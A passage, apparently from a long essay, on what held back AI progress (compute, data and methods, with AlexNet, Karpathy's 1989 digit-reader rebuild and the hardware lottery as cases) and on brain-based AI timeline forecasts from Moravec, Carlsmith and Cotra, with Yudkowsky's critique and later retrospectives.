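| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language models, many tests | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Language models catching up with earlier ones | 60 times | not shown |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small language models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.65 |
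| Gundlach | Language models, data and size fixed | 1.6 times | not shown |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this work and gives a personal best guess of a tenfold gain per year, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times. Its writer, who co-wrote one of the estimates, admits that the evidence is poor. The model behind that estimate assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given time, and a critic calculated that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. A simple comparison supports a gain of at least a few times per year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times per year.

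Some of the disagreement is over what counts as an algorithmic gain. Most estimates for language models include any saving in compute, even what developers gain by choosing better text. In Patel and Han's experiment, using text from 2025 instead of 2019 cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while newer network designs cut it by a factor of only 3.7. To separate method from data, the relevant figure is 3.7 over six years, though it comes from models far smaller than commercial ones. Separate gains also don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements one at a time, the results implied that together they would cut compute by a factor of 21.7, but using them all together cut it by a factor of 7.9.

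None of these figures includes the remedies' largest benefit. Patel and Han point out that much of the work on network design made bigger training runs possible, for example by keeping the error signal from vanishing or exploding. A measure of compute saved barely captures that. Hernandez and Brown's measure has a similar gap, because it starts with AlexNet and leaves out the decades of work that produced it. They suspect that progress before a machine can first do something is often far greater than the progress measured afterwards. Extending a rate from the table back to 1956 would therefore misrepresent how far the methods of that time had to go.

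## Which factor held the field back

A breakthrough in AI needs machines, data and methods together. The simplest way to explain its date is to look for whichever of them arrived last:

date of breakthrough = latest date at which any prerequisite became ready + time needed to combine them

A prerequisite is something that must exist before people can make a given invention. The bottleneck is the prerequisite that would have made the invention happen sooner if it alone had arrived earlier. In this model, only the last prerequisite to arrive can be the bottleneck, however essential the others are. If two prerequisites arrive last at the same time, the earlier arrival of just one would not have made the invention happen sooner.

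In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) thinks that most breakthroughs in computer science need many things and can fail for lack of any one of them. Hooker takes the comparison from Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, which opens by saying that happy families are all alike but every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. A marriage can also fail for lack of any one of the many things it needs.

### Image recognition in 2012

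In the ImageNet contest, each program had five guesses per photograph to name the object shown, choosing from 1,000 categories. In 2012 the winning entry failed to guess the right label for 15.3% of the test photographs. The runner-up, which combined several programs that used hand-designed image features, failed on 26.2%.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winner, now called AlexNet. It had eight layers, 650,000 units and 60 million weights, and training one such network took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. The winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points.

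AlexNet's design was mostly old. Understanding AI compares it with a network Yann LeCun described in 1998, which had seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet had one more layer and a thousand times as many weights.

| Prerequisite | When it was ready |
|---|---|
| A network of this type trained with backpropagation | 1989 |
| GPUs that could run ordinary programs | 2007 |
| ImageNet | 2009 |
| Tests showing that rectifiers work well | 2009 to 2011 |
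| The GTX 580 | late 2010 |
| Dropout | 2012 |

Dropout switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorize its examples. If AlexNet needed dropout to win, the last factor to arrive was a new method, and the team combined everything within months. If a somewhat worse network would still have won without dropout, the last factor was the graphics card, and the delay was nearly two years.

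The AlexNet team had barely enough compute and data. Their network was too big for one GPU's memory, so they split it across two. The 1.2 million training images were also too few for a network that size, and it memorized them until the team added dropout and trained on randomly shifted and mirrored copies. They wrote that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

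In comments added to a 2017 reprint of their AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton say that the networks of the 1980s needed far more labeled data and "hugely more computation". They call Fei-Fei Li's dataset the essential missing ingredient. Li herself gives equal credit to networks, data and GPUs, which she says came together for the first time in AlexNet.

### Trading one input for another

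The model wrongly treats each prerequisite as either ready or not, when compute and method can partly replace each other. If the cost of computing halves every thirteen months, EfficientNet's 44-fold saving in compute over AlexNet is worth about six years, so a team that somehow had that 2019 design could have afforded AlexNet's result in about 2006. The ImageNet dataset would then have been the bottleneck. But EfficientNet's basic layout came from a program that trained and compared a great many candidates, and nobody in 2006 could have paid for that search.

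A better model for these two inputs multiplies them:

affordable compute × efficiency of the method ≥ amount needed

If affordable compute doubles every thirteen months and efficiency doubles every sixteen, the rate Hernandez and Brown measured for image networks after 2012, the product of the two factors doubles about every seven months. Making either factor ten times larger then brings the breakthrough forward by about two years, so both are bottlenecks in this case. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different periods.

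Methods can also make up for missing data. For example, AlexNet was trained on shifted and mirrored copies of its pictures as well as the originals. But no method can learn what a leopard looks like without some information about leopards.

### The case for hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec is the best-known advocate of the view that computing power determined the pace of AI progress. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get better machines. This claim fits poorly with the period from the 1950s to the 1980s, when computers improved enormously but AI made much less progress.

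In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec attributes the delay to slow computers. He recalls that when he began to study the question, the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about a million instructions per second for twenty years, and they stayed there for another fifteen. Prices were falling steeply, so laboratories had presumably bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. If he is right, AI researchers missed most of the hardware progress of those decades. However, these are round figures from one man's recollection.

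In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in human knowledge, but general methods that could use more compute eventually did better. These cases are good evidence that the winning methods needed a lot of compute, but weaker evidence that only a lack of compute held these fields back, because each success also required a method that could use the extra compute.

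In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether the pace of AI depended on the typical researcher's computer or the largest one. If it depended on the typical one, laboratories could speed up AI by dismissing most of their researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Few people would expect that to work, because fewer researchers would be looking for better methods.

### The case for method

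John McCarthy, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop and later supervised Moravec, thought existing computers were already good enough. He joked that the field lacked the work of two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy (2007) still held this view half a century after Dartmouth. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a guide for general readers, he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them."

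McCarthy also considered why nobody had found the right ideas sooner. In a recording titled *John McCarthy*, he says that if AI takes 200 years, the hardest part of the textbook to write will be the explanation of why people didn't think of it 200 years earlier. His explanation is that people are bad at observing their own thinking, so each step takes a long time. Leibniz invented binary numbers, but it took about 150 years for Boole to find the simple algebra of true and false statements, and even Boole did not find the fuller logic that deals with "all" and "some".

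In 2010, David Chalmers thought that software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. AlexNet's 2012 advance in image recognition is evidence against this view, since its design was mostly from 1989. The history of language models fits his view better, since the transformer appeared only in 2017.

One can test McCarthy's claim against known methods. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, had a top speed of 160 million FLOP/s, so training GPT-3 on it would have taken about 60 million years. The methods that eventually worked therefore could not have produced anything like GPT-3 on McCarthy's machines. He could reply that a much better program exists and nobody has found it. No experiment rules that out, but nobody has produced the program either.

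### *Perceptrons* and the loss of belief

Other accounts blame researchers for giving up on neural networks too early. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple pictures by adjusting its weights. Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that such machines have strict limits. For example, a perceptron cannot determine whether the number of inked dots in a picture is odd or even unless at least one of its parts receives input from the whole picture. The proofs did not cover learning networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert offered only their intuitive judgement that extending perceptrons in this way would lead nowhere, and they invited others to confirm or reject it.

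Leech and colleagues write that the book convinced two generations of researchers to largely avoid neural networks. They also report that Minsky once asked a speaker how an intelligent young man could waste his time on "an idea with no future." A university course page, *History of deep learning (and some videos)*, summarizes the book's complaints in the usual way: the units could not compute "exclusive or", and computers were too weak for large networks. The second complaint was correct at the time, so mistaken belief does not fully explain the critics' influence.

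In a detailed 1996 study of the dispute, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that the proofs left researchers considerable room to disagree about what they meant for neural networks. He thought the idea that Minsky and Papert had shown the whole approach to be hopeless became the official story because researchers who programmed machines with explicit symbols and rules were establishing their rival approach and needed to justify their share of the money and authority. People rewrote the story when neural networks returned in the 1980s. If Olazaran is right, the book was as much a justification for the shift in funding as its cause, and work on networks might not have flourished even if the book had never been published.

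Disbelief continued after the 1980s. Shortly before AlexNet, a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gives no insight into how to design a vision system.

But some researchers always believed in neural networks, so disbelief can explain only part of the delay. By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's networks, which at one point read more than 10% of the checks deposited in the United States. He and others still got poor results on larger and more complex pictures. Hinton never lost confidence in networks, yet he had to wait until 2012 for the breakthrough. More believers might have found better methods sooner or raised money for bigger machines, but confidence alone did not make the networks of the 1990s work on photographs. Lack of interest is a more plausible cause of delay between 1970, when an efficient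 way to do backpropagation existed, and 1986, when it became popular.

### Changing one factor at a time

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader, a network with 9,760 weights trained on 7,291 small pictures. Training took about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, compared with three days on the original Sun workstation. The original pictures seem to have been lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. He then changed the method and the data separately and tested each version on 2,007 other digits.

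| Version | Errors on new digits |
|---|---|
| The original, as reported in 1989 | 5.0% |
| Karpathy's copy | 4.1% |
| Newer methods, same amount of data | 1.6% |
| 1989 methods, seven times the data | 2.7% |
| Newer methods and seven times the data | 1.25% |

The newer methods included a better measure of error, shifted copies of the pictures, dropout and rectifiers. Together they cut mistakes by about 60% without a larger network or any new pictures. Karpathy estimated that they would have lengthened the original training from three days to almost twelve, which LeCun could have managed. Better methods alone would therefore have greatly improved results on this task in 1989.

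The test of more data is harder to interpret, because Karpathy also increased the number of passes through the collection from 23 to 100. Together, the two changes required about thirty times as much computation as the original training, or about three months on the Sun workstation. However, LeCun's group wrote in the 1990s that they had been starved for data and could have got much better results with a larger collection.

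Karpathy ran out of easy improvements at this point and concluded that further progress in 1989 would have required a bigger computer. He watched the test score as he made his choices, which tends to inflate the result. He also knew which ideas had survived thirty-three years of research, while someone in 1989 would have had to find them among many bad ones. Even in the early 1990s, testing one change to a digit network on 60,000 examples could take up to three weeks, a pace of about seventeen tests a year. Slow computers therefore delayed the discovery of methods as well as their use.

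Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had come close to the opposite test in 2010. They used plain backpropagation, an ordinary multilayer network and a standard collection of digits from the 1990s, but the network was much larger than usual and they trained it on a GPU. Its error rate of 0.35% was a record. They also trained it on distorted copies of the digits. A recent small-scale repeat of the experiment suggests that these copies mattered, since its error rate was 1.2% with them and no better than 2.0% without them. The new element in 2010 was still the GPU's speed, because distorting pictures was an older idea.

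### Methods that pay off only on large machines

Karpathy tried one more modern idea on the 1989 task, a tiny transformer for pictures. It did no better than the old design. Experiments on language by Gundlach and colleagues offer a possible reason. They trained transformers and LSTMs (the older design that reads one word at a time) on the same web text, at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million weights. Then they measured how the error in predicting the next word fell as they used more compute:

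error = 1.9 + A × C⁻ᵃ

C is the compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the estimated error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can always guess the next word. The exponent a was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's error therefore falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage depends on how much compute the developer has. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much as the transformer at a harder target.

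Extending the curves to about 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by correcting a mistaken rule for dividing compute between larger networks and more text. The other improvements in the calculation add only a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The two changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade of progress might amount to only a factor of 20.

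The large figures are uncertain because the curves extrapolate about five powers of ten beyond the experiments. A 25% change in the gap between the two exponents moves the total to anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap with transformers. It is more certain that this gap grows within the measured range.

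If one extends the fitted curves downwards instead, they meet at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, where the transformer would have no advantage. LeCun's workstation would have needed more than a year to do that much arithmetic. This is another long extrapolation, but it fits Karpathy's failure to improve the digit reader with a transformer. Someone who had thought of the transformer in 1989 could have tested it fairly and then dropped it. In such a case it makes little sense to ask whether hardware or method was the bottleneck, because people needed the hardware to see the method's advantage.

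### The hardware lottery

Hooker says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. In her account, neural networks lost this lottery for decades because ordinary processors had to fetch numbers from memory through a narrow channel, which made the networks' matrix multiplications slow.

Engineers tried to build suitable machines. The Connection Machine of 1985 had many processors working at once, but Hooker says its designers favoured logic programs. Special chips for neural networks followed in the 1990s but soon disappeared, because without a mass market like the one for GPUs, nobody could keep paying for new versions. Even recently, developing a new generation of chips typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years. GPUs could train neural networks with far less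 equipment than ordinary processors. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team trained networks of similar size on three machines with GPUs.

Software can also hold the field back. Until the 1990s, most AI researchers worked in Lisp or Prolog, programming languages suited to logical rules. Hooker says building neural networks in them was cumbersome. LeCun's 1989 digit reader ran in a form of Lisp, but only after he and a colleague wrote their own simulator.

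Hooker's strongest claim, that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with many layers on ordinary processors, goes too far. LeCun's check readers and the networks of the 1980s had several layers and came before GPUs. Leech and colleagues call the hardware lottery an incomplete explanation because the 2012 result also relied on many improvements in method. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

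If ordinary processors had kept getting cheaper at the rate of the previous decades, they would have taken a little under seven years to match the 72.6-fold speed-up that GPUs gave in 2009. On that estimate, AlexNet might have come at the end of the 2010s without the GPUs developed for video games. The delay could have been shorter, since many programs gained much less from GPUs, or longer, since prices fell more slowly after the mid-2010s.

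Hooker expects the hardware lottery to matter more as companies design chips around today's networks. Her example is the capsule network, a 2017 image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, which runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, because the newest hardware favours transformers. Text diffusion writes a passage by repeatedly refining a rough version of the whole. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is less fatalistic and recommends that researchers write methods for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is common, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it.

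### How much earlier could each breakthrough have come?

Seppo Linnainmaa published an efficient form of backpropagation in 1970, and training the digit reader of 1989 took roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The CDC 6600, a supercomputer sold from 1964, could do about a million FLOP a second and would have finished the training in about a day. It is a reasonable conjecture that a team with access to such a machine could have built a digit reader in the early 1970s, if it had scanned several thousand digits and seen that Linnainmaa's method applied to networks. Hardware alone does not explain the delay, most of which fell in years when few people worked on networks.

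For photographs, the record leaves much less room for an earlier breakthrough. ImageNet appeared in 2009 and the GTX 580 in late 2010, so with the same budget AlexNet could hardly have come more than about two years earlier. A team with more money might have succeeded sooner, since the fastest supercomputers were fast enough by the mid-2000s. The contest used less than a tenth of the ImageNet pictures, so the students Li first planned to hire could have labeled that part in about a year and a half, if labeling time is proportional to the number of pictures. Someone with a supercomputer and several million dollars might therefore have succeeded around 2005. But that person would have had to bet on neural networks when most experts thought them a dead end, and would probably have needed many training runs to get one right.

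Self-taught chess probably could not have come much earlier than AlphaZero in 2017. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro at IBM had a small network that learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached nearly the level of the best human players. The basic approach existed 25 years before AlphaZero, but there wasn't enough computing power to apply it to chess. A company might have assembled enough ordinary hardware a few years before 2017, at great expense.

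Language models may have been delayed the most. Google already had enough text to train GPT-3 in 2005. Ten thousand graphics cards from 2012, at about $500 each, could have trained it in two years if they had worked together perfectly. They would not have, because each card had little memory and the connections between machines were slow. Even at several times the cost, a large company could have afforded the attempt and had a model like GPT-3 by the middle of the decade. But the transformer had not been invented, and no company had good evidence that such a large network would be worth building. OpenAI got that evidence by training increasingly large models between 2018 and 2020.

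## Attempts to read a date off the brain

The objection from the long wait uses AI's late arrival to argue that the brain proves nothing about machines. Some forecasters make the opposite mistake, if it is one, and try to get a date from the brain. They estimate how much calculation a brain does, extend the trend in computers until machines can match it, and expect human-level AI at about that time. The calculation is simple:

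years to wait = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth)

People can measure how much compute is available today and how fast it has been growing. The compute needed for a breakthrough is harder to determine. A brain anchor is an estimate of it based on the brain or its evolution.

### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, who blamed slow computers for the slow progress of AI, revised his brain-based estimates several times. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and put the brain at about 10¹² operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' machines could do. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers within about ten years. By the end of the decade he no longer expected such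 an effort, and thought a suitable supercomputer was about twenty years away.

For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its function was better understood than that of most nervous tissue, and robot vision programs already did some of the same work. Moravec set out a later version of the calculation in 1998:

1. The retina checks about a million points for edges and movement, ten times a second.
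2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴.

In 1988 he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

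Moravec tested the 1998 figure against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But he had no separate way to measure that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

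### Did Moravec predict 2010 or 2028?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats Moravec's forecast as an early example of a method that he thinks always fails. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) includes an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec predicts in 1988 that human-level AI will arrive in about 2010.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec projects that a $10 million supercomputer will reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer will do so by 2030. One heading puts human equivalence forty years away, which would be 2028. One reader took him to mean any time between 2010 and 2030.

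The later date fits Moravec's other writing better. In 1998 he argued that nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so AI would have to wait for cheap hardware, which he expected in the 2020s. In a later article, *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with computers running 10¹⁴ instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

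Moravec's forecast for supercomputers was good, if a little cautious. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over 10¹³ operations per second. He was wrong if he meant that AI would arrive with the first such machine, but if he meant 2028, it is too early to judge.

### How much does a brain compute?

The most thorough attempt to answer this is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than thirty experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software.

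His preferred method counts signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another. Carlsmith thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each one:

low estimate: 10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

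high estimate: 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A model of the brain must also work out when each neuron fires. Joe Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for that, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

The range is wide because neuroscientists can't reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into signals while an animal is behaving normally, and they don't know which of the brain's many chemical processes matter for thinking. A simple model of a neuron may leave out something essential, while most of the computation in a detailed one may make no difference. An estimate based on one very detailed model is about 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain.

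Moravec's method has similar problems. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion, adapts to different light levels and signals when something expected fails to appear. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output range from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Scaling from retina to brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain is a thousand to a million times as large, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

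Carlsmith also tried to use physics to set an upper limit on the computing power needed to imitate a brain. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. The limit is not strict, because the brain may not erase information the way ordinary computer arithmetic does.

None of these methods finds the minimum compute needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not whether fewer would work. The blogger Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* points out that AI could need less compute than a brain because human designers can improve on blind chance, or it could need more because biology is still ahead of human technology in many ways.

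Even Carlsmith's main range covers a factor of 10,000. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, that uncertainty alone spreads the predicted date over 33 years.

If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, hardware fast enough to match the brain already exists. In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is Moravec's figure, and a single H100 from 2022 can do about 10¹⁵. But having the chip does not give anyone a program that thinks like a person. Carlsmith had warned that no date follows from his estimates, because training a network takes far more compute than running it. One image network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

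### Cotra's six anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra tried to include the cost of training. She asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. A transformative model is not quite the same as human-level AI, though writers often treat the two as interchangeable.

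She first asked how much compute such a model would need with 2020 methods. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, she treated the brain as proof that some amount of "training" can produce general intelligence, then considered six ways to measure that amount. The table gives her central estimates and the weight she put on each.

| Anchor | What it assumes | FLOP for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
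| Lifetime | Training is like one person's growth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes, with very slow feedback | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
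| Evolution | Training repeats the work of every nervous system since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six are far too low.

By a rough calculation for the lifetime anchor, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds). Cotra chose a much higher figure, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also thought a very low figure would imply a good chance of transformative AI from as much compute as DeepMind had already used on its StarCraft program.

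The three horizon anchors depend on how long a learner must wait to find out whether a change has made it better or worse, which may be an instant for a program that predicts the next word and months for a new manager. Cotra's estimate multiplies three numbers:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × number of examples × seconds per example

Yudkowsky quotes Cotra's figures as about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and 10¹³ training examples. Training then takes 10²⁹ FLOP if each example lasts one second, and 10³⁸ if each lasts 10⁹ seconds. Cotra considered the length of each example the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

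Next she estimated when somebody could afford each amount. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and that after 2025 the money spent on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the annual output of the world's largest economy. She also expected better methods to halve the compute needed every two to three years. Taking two and a half years for the last of these, the yearly gains multiply to

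1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the method. On these assumptions, it would grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Cotra expected faster growth up to 2025 and limits on some of the trends later.

Combining the two parts gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's estimates were probably too high for early dates, since it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late ones, since researchers would have time to find other approaches.

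### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought this repeated Moravec's mistake with more careful arithmetic. In his view, the date depends on how much compute people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much compute a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no good graph of the second and know almost nothing about the third. They cannot get the missing information from the brain, because engineers will not build a mind the way evolution did.

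He compares compute with energy. Nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently, and he argues that they use compute just as differently. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. He was confident that somebody who knew enough could build a mind with less compute than a brain uses.

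The comparison with energy works well against Moravec's argument but less well against Cotra's. By the time of Cotra's forecast, researchers had found that neural networks improve in a regular way as developers train them with more compute, and no such rule connects their ability with power use. This is a reason to include compute in a forecast, but it doesn't show that the amount needed is anywhere near a brain-based estimate.

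Yudkowsky also doubted that methods improve at one steady rate. He argued that if better methods halve the compute needed only every two or three years, a network design from before the transformer should have matched GPT-2 with only about twice the compute. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support his doubt, since the transformer's advantage over the older design they tested was more than twofold and grew with scale.

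One objection to Cotra's 2020 report is that its median forecast of 2050 fits a joke by the writer Charles Platt, that people always predict AI thirty years from the time of the forecast. The coincidence is a reason to check whether she chose her assumptions to get a respectable answer, but it does not show that any of them is wrong.

In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy reasonably asks how Yudkowsky can know that 2050 is too late if forecasters can learn nothing about the date from the brain. He concedes that the objection is partly fair, but says that the anchors are useless and that his separate view of how research progresses happens to suggest an earlier date. He expected researchers to find a cheaper approach than training enormous networks within thirty years.

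Carl Shulman defended both Cotra and Moravec in an online discussion of the essay. He pointed out that compute had grown by many powers of ten and the number of researchers by only a few, so forecasters had good reason to concentrate on compute. The anchors also help rule out extremes, since an AI is unlikely to need less compute than an insect's brain or far more than evolution used. Because spending would soon carry training runs across much of the range between these extremes, he thought forecasters should give a large share of their probability to the next decade or so.

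Shulman thought Moravec's method was looking fairly good by 2021. AI was booming at roughly the level of compute Moravec had pointed to, though some years later than he had predicted. Moravec had also known that developing AI would take much more compute than running one brain for a lifetime. This is a fair defence of Moravec's method as a way to predict the right few decades. Kokotajlo made a similarly modest claim about engines and the first aeroplanes.

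Another participant replied to Shulman that knowledge grows even when the number of researchers stays constant, because discoveries accumulate. Tests of chess programs showed why it is hard to settle how much progress comes from compute. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning to well under a thousandth. Hardware therefore looks more important if the target is winning in 1995, but software looks more important if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any computer.

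### What happened after 2020

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with later events. He relies on John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's related model, which adds the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Crox took his figures for actual growth from Epoch AI.

According to Alexander, forecasters expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times. They were close on spending and the price of compute, though they left out the growing length of training runs. Their large error was expecting the efficiency of methods to grow by about 30% a year, when Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or a threefold gain.

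Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition but assumed slower progress than they had measured, because a transformative model seemed harder to improve than a program for a narrow test. Alexander argues that she should have assumed faster progress, because gains are larger on hard problems, where researchers have not yet found the easy improvements.

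A twelve-power gap, which is Alexander's figure for the distance from the systems of 2020 to Cotra's target, shows how much the growth rate matters:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times (Alexander's figure for what forecasters expected) | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3 times (the same, with a threefold yearly gain from method) | 13 | 2033 |
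| 10.7 times (Epoch AI's figures) | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the estimate of progress in methods accounts for most of the difference between 22 years and 12. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 powers of ten apart, a gap that takes 23 years to cover at the slower of Alexander's two rates and 13 years at the faster.

The 3.6 figure may overstate what forecasters expected. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in compute before any gain from method, and Crox compares roughly 2.5 expected with 12 measured. The 2.5 figure fits Cotra's median better, as the first row of the table shows. Either way, forecasters expected much slower growth than Epoch AI found.

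The threefold yearly gain from better methods is disputed, with estimates ranging from 1.6-fold in experiments on small models to MIRI's 60-fold. If the gain were 1.6-fold, effective compute would grow 5.8-fold a year and the gap would take 16 years to close.

Alexander reports that Crox's recalculation moved the forecast of Davidson's model to 2030, which Alexander says matches the current mood. The new growth figures alone moved the date when AI could do all the work in the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from a second change, which Crox called more debatable. He judged that the systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and on that basis cut the estimate of the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. This change replaces an assumption about the distance to the goal with a judgement about how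 far AI has already come, so it does not test the brain anchors.

### What the record can settle

There is no consensus that human-level AI has arrived, so nobody can yet compare these forecasts with the true date. Growth in compute can already be checked, and Cotra underestimated it, but nobody can yet check her estimate of the total compute needed for human-level AI. If the gap of twelve powers of ten is too small, AI could still arrive late despite faster growth, and if it is too large, AI could arrive before effective compute reaches her target.

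The record gives some reason to doubt the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the anchors. Grok 4 was trained in 2025 with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and did not reach human-level AI. If methods had improved threefold a year since 2020, that training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, more than ten times the anchor. If methods improved by a factor of only 1.6 a year, it was equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly less than the anchor.

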